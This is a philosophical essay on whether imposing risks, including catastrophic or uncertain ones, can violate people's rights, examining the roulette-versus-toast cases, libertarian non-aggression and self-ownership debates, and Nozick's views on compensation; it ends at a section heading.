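# Whether imposing catastrophic or uncertain risks on others can violate their rights

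## What does it mean to say that a risk violates a right?

A right against risk is a person's right that others not expose them to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Almost every theory of rights includes a right that others not kill or injure us, but philosophers disagree about whether to add a right against risk. The disagreement matters outside philosophy because many things people and governments do, such as driving, running power stations and keeping weapons ready for use, endanger others but usually leave them unharmed.

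The discussion usually starts from small domestic cases. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives two. In the first, a man puts a bullet in one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she sleeps on, feeling no fear. In the second, a man makes toast, which raises the chance that his neighbour will die in a fire. Smith puts the increase in the region of one in billions.

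Most people think that the man with the revolver wrongs his neighbour and that the man with the toaster does not. Yet both men exposed her to a chance of death without asking her, and both left her as she was. If she never learns of the risk, both acts are what philosophers call pure risk impositions, in which the harm never occurs and the person exposed never finds out about the risk. Anyone who believes in rights has to explain why only the first man seems to violate hers.

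### What a right adds to a wrong

Many acts are wrong without violating anyone's rights. A rich person who gives nothing to charity may be acting wrongly, but no particular poor person can complain that he owed her the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) uses this example to explain what distinguishes claim-rights. On its definition, A has a claim-right that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it. If B breaks this duty, he wrongs A and normally owes her an apology and some compensation. Some claim-rights, such as a child's right against abuse, give every other person a duty to the holder.

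Smith uses several signs to tell whether an act infringes a claim-right or is merely a bad thing to do, and the roulette case has all of them. No amount of pleasure, the player's own or an audience's, could justify what he does. The neighbour or any bystander could permissibly use force, even extreme force, to stop him. And the state could legitimately punish him if he had no strong reason or excuse. Smith treats these signs as evidence that further argument might defeat, which seems right, but they do separate rights infringements from ordinary misconduct. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, points out that people ought not to be rude, yet nobody may use force to prevent rudeness.

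The toast case has none of these signs. A small pleasure is a good enough reason to make toast, and nobody may use force to stop it. The sign about force also matters politically. As Doody sets out the reasoning for pandemic lockdowns, if citizens have a right against a significant risk of grievous harm, the state may use coercion to prevent others from imposing that risk.

Owing compensation is another sign that someone has infringed a right, but it is hard to apply to the roulette case. The sleeper has lost nothing, so it is hard to say what the player should pay her for, and McCarthy accepts that people rarely, if ever, owe compensation merely for having put someone at risk. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, identifies a similar problem with the strength of her right. On many theories, a right is stronger the more its holder would suffer if others disregarded it, so the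 right against torture is much stronger than the right against a slap. In Bowen's version of the case, a woman plays roulette on her sleeping housemate, and the housemate's right seems very strong even though she suffers nothing.

### Infringing a right and violating it

It is sometimes permissible to act against a person's right. McCarthy imagines someone who needs a small amount of a drug to save his life. His neighbour has plenty, but she is away on holiday and he cannot ask her. Clearly he may take the drug, but it is also clear that it belongs to her and that he must make it up to her afterwards. Following the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, McCarthy thinks it would be hard to explain why he owes her this if she had no right that he leave the drug alone.

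To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate a right is to infringe it without sufficient justification. The sick man infringes his neighbour's right but does not violate it. He would have violated it if he had wanted the drug only for the kind of pleasure a glass of wine gives, or if she had needed it to save her own life. McCarthy's rule, again from Thomson, is that an infringement is permissible, roughly, when the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder.

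Some philosophers, the specificationists, do without this distinction and write the exceptions into the right itself. In their view, the neighbour only ever had a right that others not take her drugs unless they are dying and she can spare them, among many other conditions, so the sick man infringes nothing. Critics reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that nobody could ever complete the list of conditions. They also object that a right with all its exceptions built in cannot explain why an act is permissible, because one has to settle what is permissible before one can state the right. The view also leaves unexplained why the sick man owes the neighbour anything. The same dispute arises about risk. Specificationists can say that the neighbour's right never covered toasters, while their opponents can say that the man with the toaster infringes her right for a good enough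 reason.

An absolute right is one that nobody may infringe whatever good would come of it, so every infringement of it is also a violation. The drug case is strong evidence that property rights are not absolute, but much weaker evidence that the right against being killed is not. McCarthy leaves room for burdens so great that no amount of good would justify imposing them. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that people have an absolute right not to be made the victim of a homicidal project. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), came close to treating rights in general as absolute. According to Smith, Nozick denied that one may infringe a right even to reduce the total number of infringements, though he allowed for a possible exception where the alternative is a moral catastrophe. If people have an absolute right against every risk, however small,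 then nobody may do even ordinary things that impose slight risks on others, such as making toast.

### Consent, self-ownership and non-aggression

A person can release others from a duty by consenting. A householder who invites a guest in waives her claim that he stay off her property, so he does not wrong her by entering. Likewise, a researcher may expose a willing volunteer to radiation that he could not permissibly inflict on someone who had not consented. But the people whom a risky act endangers are often hard to identify, or too numerous to ask. McCarthy concludes that the agent need not seek their consent when doing so would be too onerous, provided that the good at stake sufficiently outweighs the burden on the people endangered.

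Libertarians are likely to find this too quick, since the difficulty of asking permission does not usually entitle anyone to use what belongs to somebody else. Many start from self-ownership, the view that each person has the same rights over her own body that an owner has over a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* divides full ownership into several parts. An owner controls how others use the thing. She has a right to compensation from anyone who uses it without her permission, and rights of enforcement, such as restraining someone who is about to do so. She can transfer these rights to others, and nobody can take them away without her consent.

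That bundle already contains most of the features of a rights infringement, which helps explain why self-ownership appeals to people who think about rights. However, the encyclopedia adds that if everyone owns himself, one person's right to use force must be limited by another's immunity against it, and self-ownership alone does not determine where that limit lies.

Libertarians often express much the same outlook in a non-aggression principle, which forbids starting or threatening force against another's person or property. Shooting someone is clearly force. It is less clear whether exposing her to a one-in-six chance of being shot is force if the gun doesn't fire, or whether a faulty toaster counts as a threat to the house next door. Critics already object that self-ownership condemns people whose pollution drops tiny particles on someone without her consent, and it is harder still to say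 whether imposing a chance of harm violates self-ownership.

### Three senses of chance

The word "chance" can mean at least three things. It can mean an objective chance, something like the frequency with which acts of this kind end in this kind of harm, regardless of what anyone knows. It can mean how likely the harm is given what the agent knows. Or it can mean how likely the harm is given what the agent would know if he had made the inquiries that someone in his position should have made.

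If the revolver has six chambers, about one in six rounds would be fatal over many rounds, so a frequency is available. But once the cylinder stops, the bullet's position is fixed, and an observer who could see through the metal would know that the sleeper was about to survive. Bowen discusses a similar argument by the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, who says that from an omniscient perspective "risk just disappears", leaving only a harm that will happen or one that will not. Someone who thinks that the player infringed the sleeper's right therefore cannot mean by "risk" the chance of harm given every fact about the world. They could mean the frequency instead, but the frequency depends on how much of the situation the description of the act includes. Smith acknowledges this difficulty and prefers evidential probability, the probability that the harm will follow, given the evidence that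 the agent has performed the action.

The evidence that matters in assessing a risk seems to be the evidence that the person imposing it ought to have had. Suppose a man finds a revolver in a drawer, assumes without checking that it is empty, points it at his sleeping neighbour as a joke, and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing her may have been slight on the evidence he had, but most of us would still say that he put her in danger and that she has a complaint against him. McCarthy takes a similar view of compensation, since he is inclined to excuse ignorance only if it is reasonable.

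One could also judge an act by what actually happens. Zimmerman (2006), in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, discusses Thomson's example of turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. Thomson held both that she ought not to have caused the death and that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. These claims sound less odd together if one is a judgement *ex post*, made after the outcome is known, and the other *ex ante*, made before. McCarthy assumes that permissibility depends on expected rather than actual consequences, but grants that there is a lot to be said for the other view.

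For toasters and revolvers, the choice between the three senses makes little difference, because house fires are common enough to count and a revolver has a known number of chambers. The choice matters more when nothing like the feared event has happened before. Suppose the directors of a laboratory plan an experiment nobody has tried, and a few physicists suspect that it could set off a disaster that kills everyone. There is no past frequency to go by. We don't know whether the laws of nature allow the disaster, so the chance in the world may well be one or zero, and nobody knows which. On the directors' own evidence, the chance may be low only because they have not investigated the danger.

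If rights protect people only against chances understood as frequencies, nobody can show that the experiment infringes a right until it is too late to matter. If the agent's own evidence settles the question, the directors can avoid infringing anyone's rights by staying ignorant, which is surely unacceptable. The evidence they ought to have looks like the best standard of the three, but people will disagree about how much investigation the directors owed to everyone else, and about how to derive a probability from a disputed physical theory. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* describes decisions about risk as "epistemically impaired" for similar reasons, since the person deciding does not know the outcome and is also unsure of his evidence and of the moral principles to apply to it.

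### Four possible answers

One answer to the two cases is that a risk infringes no right unless harm results. Bowen notes that Thomson saw the appeal of a right against risk but denied that we have one. On this view, the man with the toaster infringes no right, and neither does the man with the revolver if the chamber is empty. A defender of this answer therefore needs another explanation of why a bystander may tackle the man with the revolver before anyone knows whether the chamber is empty.

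McCarthy goes to the opposite extreme and holds that every risk of harm infringes a right, a claim he calls the Risk Thesis. He agrees that making toast is obviously permissible, so the example does not refute his view. The burden on the neighbour is so slight, he thinks, that very little good is enough to justify it. He points out that two people can agree about which acts are permissible and still disagree about which rights best explain the pattern. Smith objects that if the pleasure of eating toast rather than plain bread is enough to outweigh a right, it is hard to see why anyone should insist on having one.

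The answer closest to common opinion is that some risks infringe rights and others do not. The simplest version, the High Risk Thesis, draws the line at some level of probability, while Smith draws it according to whether the harm would be a normal result of the act. Either way, one has to say where the line falls and why. One objection is that a right against risk would rule out all ordinary activities, and Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, thinks this objection seems fatal without an adequate account of the threshold. People who impose risks also have rights, and Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, looks for principles that take account of both sides.

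Finally, one might permit risky acts on condition of payment, an idea Nozick explored. Endörfer argues that prohibiting risky activities that greatly benefit society is often indefensible, and expects a duty to compensate for the resulting harms to be a large part of any compromise. Holm sees significant practical problems with relying on compensation. Compensation suits a toaster fire that burns down the neighbour's shed much better than it suits roulette, since leaving the neighbour money hardly makes the game acceptable, and she cannot collect it if she dies.

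## Does the non-aggression principle forbid every risk or none?

Murray Rothbard, the economist who was the leading exponent of the non-aggression principle, counted both violence and the threat of it as aggression, and many libertarians treat the principle as absolute. The principle plainly forbids assault and theft, but it is much less clear what it implies about actions that only make harm to others more likely.

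Matt Zwolinski, a libertarian philosopher, thinks the non-aggression principle implies nothing sensible about risk. In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, Zwolinski (2013) borrows a version of the roulette case from the economist David Friedman. The principle clearly forbids me to shoot you in the head, but does it forbid me to play Russian roulette on you with one bullet in a six-shot revolver, or with five? Drivers and pilots also endanger people who have done nothing to deserve it, since a driver may have a heart attack and a plane may crash into a town. Most of us accept some of these risks and reject others, depending on how large and how likely the harm is, how important the activity is, and whether a safer one would do at a reasonable cost. An absolute ban on aggression doesn't take any of these factors into account.

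One can set out the objection as a dilemma:

1. Aggression is always wrong, whatever good would come of it.
2. An act that might harm someone is either aggression from the moment the agent does it, or aggression only if the harm comes about.
3. Suppose it is aggression only if the harm comes about. Then every risk is permissible until it hurts someone, and a man may play roulette on his neighbour with five bullets as long as the gun doesn't fire.
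4. Suppose it is aggression from the start. Then every risk is forbidden, because nearly everything people do endangers somebody slightly, and nobody may drive on a highway or fly over a city.
5. Neither result is acceptable, so an absolute ban on aggression cannot be right.

Step 2 is the weak point, because some risky acts may be aggression from the start while others are not. Zwolinski doubts that a defender of the principle can say this, because the features that distinguish driving from roulette, such as driving's usefulness, have nothing to do with whether an act is aggressive. The defender therefore has to find something that makes roulette aggressive and is absent from driving, or else give up step 1.

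### Threats and accidents

Rothbard's definition mentions threats as well as violence, which suggests one such feature. In *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, the libertarian writer George H. Smith (not the Smith who compared roulette with making toast) argues that the revolver case is first of all a threat. If someone shoots at you and misses, you needn't wait for the next bullet to hit you before you shoot back. In the same way, you may defend yourself as soon as someone points a revolver at your head, no matter how many bullets it holds, and even if it turns out to be empty.

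He says accidents are a separate category. If someone threatens to kill you unless you walk a narrow plank across a chasm, and you fall, nobody would call your death an accident, whereas deaths in car and plane crashes usually are accidents. He adds that people who dislike the risks of driving can stay off the road. People who fear that a plane will hit their house can move somewhere safer, and they don't own the airspace anyway.

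This deals well with the revolver. On this view, the player acts wrongly whether or not the gun fires, and a bystander may stop him in time. The view even seems to cover a sleeping victim, since the test is whether a reasonable person would interpret the act as a serious threat, and anyone watching would. But a reasonable person takes a pointed revolver seriously because it might well be loaded. If everyone knows that it is a stage prop, there is nothing to defend against. So whether an act is a threat still depends partly on probability, even if it doesn't depend on the exact number of bullets.

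The harder test is a grave risk imposed without threatening anyone. Suppose a man keeps a large quantity of unstable explosive in his cellar to experiment with, and the chance that it will destroy the street this year is five in six. He aims it at no one and would be horrified if his neighbours died. On George Smith's division this looks like a risk of accident, so it belongs with driving, although the odds are those of a six-chamber revolver with five bullets. The philosopher David Sobel gives a starker example in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, where people clear land with explosives, foreseeing that the blast will kill the people next door. They neither aim at these deaths nor make use of them. Sobel is criticising Michael Otsuka's proposal that self-ownership protects us, roughly, only from people who intentionally use us as a means. But the example is just as awkward for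 anyone who thinks Russian roulette is wrong because the player takes aim.

One could reply, surely correctly, that a cellar full of explosive is itself a threat and that a reasonable neighbour would see it as one. But "threat" then just means a sufficiently serious danger, which leaves the original question of how serious a danger must be.

The advice to move is much more persuasive when someone builds a house beside an existing airfield than when the house was there first. By libertarian standards, an airfield operator who arrives later should need the homeowner's agreement, and telling her to leave lets him use her property without paying for it. Staying off the road also doesn't help a pedestrian whom a car hits on the pavement. And nobody can move away from some risks, such as an experiment that might kill everyone, so the freedom to go elsewhere gives no protection against them.

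Rothbard himself set a stricter standard in *The Ethics of Liberty*, where he required a threat to be palpable, immediate and direct, and to show itself in an overt act. He feared that governments would otherwise use any remote danger as an excuse for force, and he cited the argument for Prohibition that drinkers were more likely to commit crimes. The requirement is part of how he defined aggression, not only a limit on self-defense, so a man who has begun no overt attack has not aggressed against anyone, however dangerous he may be.

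Rothbard can separate Zwolinski's two cases because the man who aims a revolver meets this requirement and the ordinary driver does not. But the man with the explosive in his cellar does not seem to meet it either, at least until a fire starts. Immediacy concerns how soon a harm would come and has little to do with how likely or how bad it would be, so a bomb that will certainly go off in ten years is not an immediate threat.

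Rothbard's view of pollution makes this harder to accept. Sobel (2012) reports in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* that Rothbard thought the remedy for air pollution was simply to forbid people to put pollutants into the air. According to the philosopher Jesse Spafford, Rothbard elsewhere limited trespass to contact that people can sense, which includes smoke and smells. Even with that limit, a whiff of smoke that drifts onto a neighbour's land is aggression, while imposing a large chance of killing her may not be. If she has rights over her body because it matters what happens to it, it is hard to see why they would protect her from the smoke and not from the explosive.

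### Can convention draw the line?

David Gordon, in a reply published by the Mises Institute, denies that the concept of aggression has to determine which risks are permissible. He thinks Zwolinski makes a common libertarian mistake, which is to assume that a concept must apply to everything or nothing unless nature sets its limits. On Gordon's reading, Rothbard left the limits of harm to convention, or the prevailing understanding in a society. A little smoke from a neighbour's chimney does not count as harm because people do not regard it as harm. Gordon thinks the objection about risk fails for the same reason.

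He is right that a line can be real without being natural. Nothing in nature determines the age at which a child becomes an adult, but every legal system sets one, and nobody concludes that everyone is an adult or that no one is. So step 2 of the dilemma is too quick if it assumes that a line between risky acts must follow from the meaning of "aggression" alone.

But the reply creates a problem for libertarians. Sobel points out that our conventions about property also allow some redistributive taxation, which most people do not think infringes anyone's property rights. Defenders of self-ownership appeal to people's rights to argue that this convention is mistaken. If a society's prevailing understanding determines what counts as aggression, they cannot use that argument wherever most people accept the tax.

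Gordon could answer that convention only fills in details. Natural rights would forbid roulette and permit driving with good brakes, and each society could draw its own line between them. This position is sensible, and law works in roughly this way. But it still needs a reason, independent of convention, for forbidding roulette and permitting driving, and Zwolinski's complaint was that the non-aggression principle doesn't provide one.

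Conventions also take time to develop. People have had more than a century to form settled expectations about cars, but they have none about a technology that appeared last year. If a factory in one country endangers people in another whose customs are stricter, Gordon's reply gives no way to decide whose customs count. The reply works best for the risks that worried us least to begin with, which are familiar risks among people who share a way of life.

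### Weighing the risk against the ban

The philosopher J. C. Lester accepts that imposing a risk is itself aggression. In *The Non-Aggression Principle (i.e., Respecting Liberty) is Necessary and Sufficient for Libertarianism*, he says that the man with the revolver aggresses even if the gun doesn't fire, because he uses someone else's property, her head, in a dangerous game without her permission. Likewise, a robber who makes you obey him at gunpoint has aggressed against you even if he never shoots. Lester suggests that the degree of the aggression is something like the sum the victim would have to be paid to accept the risk.

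If the non-aggression principle forbids every risk, it seems that nobody may drive. Lester avoids this conclusion in *A Critical Commentary on the Zwolinski 2013 “Libertarianism and Liberty” Essays* by arguing that a ban is aggression too. If I need a fire to keep warm and cook my food, and you stop me from lighting it because the smoke reaches you, you impose a burden on me. Lester concludes that the absolute version of the principle is inconsistent, because in cases like this it forbids both the fire and the ban. He says that where liberties clash, people should instead minimise aggression, perhaps by having one side pay damages to the other, and that this does not require exact measurement.

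Suppose that a thousand neighbours would each accept a penny to put up with the slight danger from a man's wood fire, and that he would want fifty pounds to go without it. Allowing the fire costs the neighbours ten pounds in total and banning it costs him fifty, so he may light it. In the roulette case, the sleeper would want an enormous sum to accept a one-in-six chance of death, and might refuse any sum. The player values his fun far less, so he may not play. Comparing costs in this way gives the right answer in both cases, and it also gives answers in all the cases between them.

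This is probably the most promising of the libertarian replies, but it depends on which costs one counts. Lester defines aggression as *proactive* interference, so a bystander who tackles the roulette player presumably commits none, because he is responding to an interference that the player began. Why, then, does someone who puts out the fire commit aggression, when the man with the fire first sent smoke and sparks over the fence? The obvious difference is that the man needs his fire and the player does not need his game. That is a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it is one of the ordinary considerations that Zwolinski said the principle could not take into account, and it is doubtful that Lester has derived it from non-aggression alone.

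Measuring aggression by the compensation victims would accept also means that endangering poor people counts as less aggressive. A poor family might take a hundred pounds to live with the same risk of death for which a rich family would demand ten thousand. Lester warns that not everything reduces to money, so he need not accept this result, but he would then need another measure of aggression.

Finally, a policy of minimising aggression seems to let us aggress against one person to prevent more aggression against others. Lester answers that people should follow a general rule against violating liberty, even when a violation seems likely to increase liberty overall, because such violations do not work in the long run. This may be true, but it makes each person's protection depend on a prediction. Lester also accepts preventive detention in principle. If we know that someone is a serious enough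 danger, perhaps from his past crimes, then locking him up imposes less on him than his freedom would impose on his potential victims. Rothbard, who also calls his principle the non-aggression principle, requires an overt act, which would rule out imprisoning a man who has not begun an attack.

### Why infringements cannot all count the same

Philosophers have had much the same argument about self-ownership. If owning my body gives me a right against every unwanted contact with it and every risk to it, the right seems too restrictive, since others can hardly do anything without infringing it. But if we weaken the right enough to allow ordinary life, it may also allow people to do terrible things to one another.

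Sobel thinks the difficulty comes from holding two claims together. The first, which he calls No Lower Limit, is that a harm or risk infringes your rights however small it is. The second, All Infringements are Equal, is that it takes the same amount of good to justify any infringement, whether it is a scratch or the loss of a kidney. If both are true, a pilot who flies over your head with a one-in-a-trillion chance of crashing into you infringes your right and needs as strong a justification as someone who takes your kidney. Even throwing a stick for a dog might be impermissible, because the stick could hit somebody behind a bush.

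One response is to give up No Lower Limit and say that very small risks infringe no rights. Nozick gave a reason to think libertarians cannot do this. They hold that stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so they recognise no minimum for harms that are certain. It is then hard to see a principled minimum for harms that are merely possible.

Sobel adds several objections of his own. If small risks infringe no rights, the state could, without violating anyone's property rights, hold a lottery that gave each rich person a small chance of losing his fortune. It could run a similar lottery for organs. Many people, acting separately and each staying below the limit, could make your death almost certain without anyone infringing your rights. A limit on the risk to each person also stays the same however many people are exposed. A carcinogen that kills one in a billion of those who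 inhale it is a small matter if one person inhales it, but if a billion people do, we should expect about one death.

Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Otsuka, who combine self-ownership with an egalitarian view of natural resources, have suggested four exceptions that a defender of self-ownership might adopt, singly or together. An act might infringe no rights if it was very unlikely to affect the person, if the harm would be trivial, if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, or if the benefits to others were enormous. Sobel agrees that each of these matters but finds the list ad hoc. An exception for unforeseeable harms does not cover pilots, who know that planes sometimes crash. Exceptions for very small risks and very large benefits give no way to distinguish a moderate risk from a high one.

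He recommends giving up the other claim, so that the justification an act needs depends on the size and likelihood of the harm it threatens. For example, an act that causes a certain amount of harm by infringing a right might have to do at least twenty times as much good. A one-in-six chance of death counts as a sixth of a death, so the roulette player would have to do as much good as saving more than three lives. If a flight carries a one-in-a-trillion chance of death for each of a million people on the ground, the expected harm is a millionth of a death, and the flight need only do as much good as saving a fifty-thousandth of a life. Getting a few hundred passengers home is plausibly worth that. Sobel can also explain why roulette with a vast number of chambers still seems impermissible when a normal flight does not, even if the two carry the same chance of death, because the flight does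 far more good.

Sobel uses twenty only as an illustration, and admits that perhaps no single number fits all our judgements. Most people think it permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, which does only five times as much good as harm. Yet they do not think a surgeon may take one person's kidney to save another's life. He suggests that harms people intend might need a larger multiplier than harms they merely foresee.

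Libertarians will worry more that Sobel's proposal also permits some redistribution. If slight infringements need only slight justification, then it will often be permissible to take a little money from a person who will hardly miss it and give it to someone in serious need. Libertarians must also say how to measure the seriousness of an infringement. An objective measure may override a person's own view of what matters most to her, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that she owns herself. If the measure is how much she minds, people who mind less get less protection, so one may impose more danger on a calm person than on an anxious one. These problems do not show that Sobel's proposal is false, but they suggest that a theory of self-ownership that permits air travel must also permit some taxes.

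### Vague boundaries and a narrower right

Jessica Flanigan, who defends self-ownership, replies that vague boundaries do not refute the theory. Nobody can say exactly when a nudge becomes a shove, but we do not conclude that there is no right against being shoved. Theories that reject self-ownership will also have borderline cases. Her reply is a fair response to anyone who demands an exact probability at which a risk begins to infringe a right.

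But the plane with a one-in-a-trillion chance of crashing into you is not a borderline case. No Lower Limit clearly implies that the pilot infringes your rights, which is very hard to believe. Flanigan has a second argument that addresses this problem more directly. Spafford's *Social Anarchism and the Rejection of Moral Tyranny* reports her view that one can always patch a moral theory until it gives only acceptable results, and that a simple theory with some unsavoury implications is better than a patched one. Her warning about patches is sound and applies to the list of four exceptions. However, simplicity counts for little if the theory condemns nearly everything people do. Critics have pointed out that if every unwanted contact infringes a right, people infringe one another's rights by breathing out carbon dioxide or turning on a flashlight.

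Spafford tries to do better by revising the right itself. He holds that an act infringes your self-ownership only if it results in physical contact with your body and is not the only way to provide someone with "supplemental benefit", meaning benefit that does not come from the contact. Suppose a woman finds her roommate asleep on the kitchen floor and pours water on his head for fun. All her enjoyment comes from the contact, so she infringes his right. If she instead starts a robot vacuum cleaner, knowing that it will bump into him, and has no other way to clean the floor, she does not infringe his right, because she would have benefited just as much had he not been there. But if she could have cleaned the floor just as well by sweeping around him, she does infringe it. By the same reasoning, a factory whose dust settles on people's skin does not infringe their rights if there is no cleaner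 way to make its products.

Spafford's account of self-ownership might look too permissive. Spafford considers a thrill-seeker who throws glass bottles from the top of a twenty-storey building because he loves to see them hit the street. The thrill-seeker knows that the glass will seriously injure some pedestrians, but he takes no pleasure in that, and nothing else would thrill him as much. On Spafford's account, he therefore does not infringe their self-ownership. Spafford answers that the pedestrians have a different right, a claim to a fair distribution of advantage, under which nobody should end up worse off than others except through her own choices. The thrill-seeker's use of the bottles leaves them worse off than he is. Spafford concedes that they would have no such claim if it left them no worse off than him, and that this is counterintuitive, though he thinks it may seem so only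 because such a case is hard to imagine properly.

The right might also be too restrictive, since a busker or a stranger who asks the time benefits only because sound reaches other people's ears. Spafford replies that many people find such approaches a nuisance, that polite strangers begin with "sorry to bother you", and that anyone who wants to perform or ask for something can get consent first.

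This is an ingenious treatment of pollution, and it is less ad hoc than a list of exceptions because Spafford derives it from a more general principle about how people come to own things. It does not help much with risk. His first condition requires actual contact, so the man who plays roulette and hits an empty chamber does not infringe his neighbour's self-ownership, which is the result in step 3 of the dilemma. The claims to a fair distribution do not obviously help her either, since she wakes up no worse off. The second condition causes trouble even when the harm occurs. If a power station explodes and kills people in the next town, and its owners could not have generated as much electricity any other way, they have not infringed anyone's self-ownership. The dead may have a distributive claim, because others fared better. But if a disaster left everyone equally badly off, including the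 people who caused it, it is hard to see what claim anyone would have under either part of the theory.

### If non-aggression is only a presumption

The dilemma depends on step 1, which a libertarian can reject. Zwolinski distinguishes an absolute prohibition on aggression from a strong but rebuttable presumption against it, and he objects to the absolute version. Jason Kuznicki, an editor at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that a presumption is probably the right approach, but doubts that libertarians need the revolution in their thinking that Zwolinski calls for. Kuznicki compares the non-aggression principle to physicists' model of a billiard ball as a perfect sphere on a perfectly flat table, which is false but close enough to be useful, and which they can refine when they need to. He recommends the philosopher Michael Huemer's reading of the principle as a strong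 but rebuttable presumption, and adds that Huemer still reaches very radical conclusions.

If non-aggression is a presumption, every risk can count as aggression without every risk being forbidden. The driver and the roulette player both need a reason for endangering others, and only the driver has one. McCarthy's Risk Thesis works in much the same way. This reading removes the contradiction between the principle and everyday life, so anyone who accepts it has a good answer to Zwolinski's dilemma as stated.

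But part of the objection remains. If the presumption is equally strong against all aggression, a pilot needs as good a reason as someone who shoots a bystander, and flying is still forbidden. So the presumption has to weaken as the danger gets smaller, as Sobel proposed. But then it is hard to keep the presumption strong against other small intrusions. Zwolinski asks whether one may impose a very small tax on billionaires to vaccinate tens of thousands of desperately poor children. If my pleasure in a slice of toast can outweigh your right against a one-in-a-billion chance of death, it is hard to see why the children's lives can't outweigh a billionaire's right to a few dollars. Lester replies that nobody needs taxes to develop vaccines and that taxes slow economic growth. Even if he is right, his argument is about the effects of taxation and doesn't show that the tax violates anyone's rights.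 A libertarian could say instead that the tax takes money deliberately, while the toaster endangers the neighbour only as a side effect. That is a real difference, but relying on it requires a further principle about intention that doesn't also excuse the people who clear their land with explosives.

Kuznicki's comparison with physics is also too favourable. A physicist can measure friction and use the rest of mechanics to calculate its effect on the ball, but a libertarian cannot work out from the presumption how much danger a given benefit justifies. He has to consider the size and likelihood of the harm, the importance of the activity and the alternatives to it, as everyone else does.

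A presumption against endangering others puts the burden of proof on the person who imposes the risk, not on the people exposed to it. This hardly matters in the case of toast, where the justification is obvious. It matters more when nobody knows how great the danger is, as with the laboratory's untried experiment. The directors would have to show that the risk is small enough to be justified by the good they expect, even if the worried physicists could not prove that the disaster will happen.

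Even someone who meets this burden may owe something to the people he endangers, as the sick man owes his neighbour for the drug. Nozick thought that people might be free to impose some risks if they pay compensation.

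## May people impose risks if they pay for them?

Nozick took up this question in an argument against anarchism. He imagines a society without a government, in which most people pay a private agency to protect them and a few independents punish wrongdoers themselves. Suppose one independent decides who is guilty by reading tea leaves. May the agency stop him before anyone knows whether he is right? Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, describes Nozick's argument as a reply to libertarian anarchists such as Rothbard, who thought that no state could exist without violating rights. If the agency had to wait until its clients were harmed, it could hardly grow into a state.

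Some harms violate a person's rights, and Nozick asks how small a chance of such a harm also violates them. If stealing a penny violates a right, a threshold based on the chance of a harm multiplied by its size could be no higher than a penny. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10,000 would then violate a right too. Nozick adds that the line might depend on something other than probability, but he knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind. Smith later based the line on what normally happens. McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, thinks that one can answer Nozick's argument. According to Warren, however, McKerlie also concludes that natural-rights theories cannot successfully make exceptions for risky actions.

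Nozick could not say how much risk people may impose on others, so he asked what someone who exceeds that limit, or might exceed it, owes the person put at risk.

### Why payment is not always enough

Nozick calls an act a boundary crossing if it enters, without a person's consent, the area her rights protect. The person who crosses the boundary fully compensates her if she ends up no worse off than she would have been otherwise. He need not pay for losses that she could have avoided by taking reasonable precautions. If his sparks set fire to her shed and she could easily have put the fire out with a hose but didn't, he owes her only for the damage that would have happened even if she had used it.

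Why not let people cross any boundary they like, as long as they pay? One problem is that some of them will expect to get away without paying. Let *p* be the chance that someone catches the person who crosses, *G* his gain, *C* the compensation, *D* the distress of arrest and trial, and *E* the cost of the proceedings. According to Nozick, the prospect of paying is unlikely to deter him if

*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*.

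Suppose a thief can gain $1,000 and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught. If caught, he will owe $1,000 in compensation and $1,000 in costs, and suffer distress worth another $500. His expected loss is $500 and his expected gain is $800, so he steals. Since having to pay if caught doesn't deter him, there is good reason to punish people who try to avoid paying, but this reason doesn't apply to someone who leaves his name and a cheque.

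Nozick has two arguments that do apply to honest payers. One concerns how the gains from exchange are divided. Suppose you would pay up to $500 to use my field for a day, and I would accept anything over $100. If you need my permission, we will agree on a price in between and share the $400 gain. If you may simply use the field and compensate me afterwards, you owe me $100 and keep the whole gain, which seems unfair. The law could instead require you to pay what we would have agreed on, which Nozick calls market compensation, but the only reliable way to find that price is to let us bargain.

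The other argument concerns fear. Someone who hears that a man broke his arm and collected $2,000 may think the man was lucky. But if a stranger tells her that he may break her arm next month and will pay her $2,000 if he does, she will be afraid all month. Even an offer of $500 more than full compensation would not remove her fear. She would not be frightened if the stranger said instead that he might take her car and pay for all the inconvenience. Nozick concludes that a society that permitted assault in exchange for payment would frighten everyone, including people who are never assaulted. Those people would receive nothing for their fear, because no particular attacker caused it.

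He is probably right about what such a society would be like. He admits that he cannot fully explain why people fear a harm when they would welcome the harm and the payment together. He also concedes that fear would not be a very deep explanation of why we prohibit assault if people who grew up among random assaults would learn to tolerate them.

Fear also does not seem to explain what is wrong in the roulette case, since the sleeping neighbour feels none. Nozick could reply that other people would be afraid if they knew that the rules allowed such games. But her complaint would then depend on how everyone else would feel, and surely she has one of her own. Nozick's later discussion of the independents supports this. He says that someone who uses a very unreliable procedure once every ten years will not cause general fear, but that others may stop him anyway, so there must be some other reason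 for stopping him. Nozick does mention other reasons against allowing people to cross boundaries for a fee. Allowing this treats people as means and leaves their plans at the mercy of others, and some injuries may be impossible to compensate.

### Why some crossings need no consent

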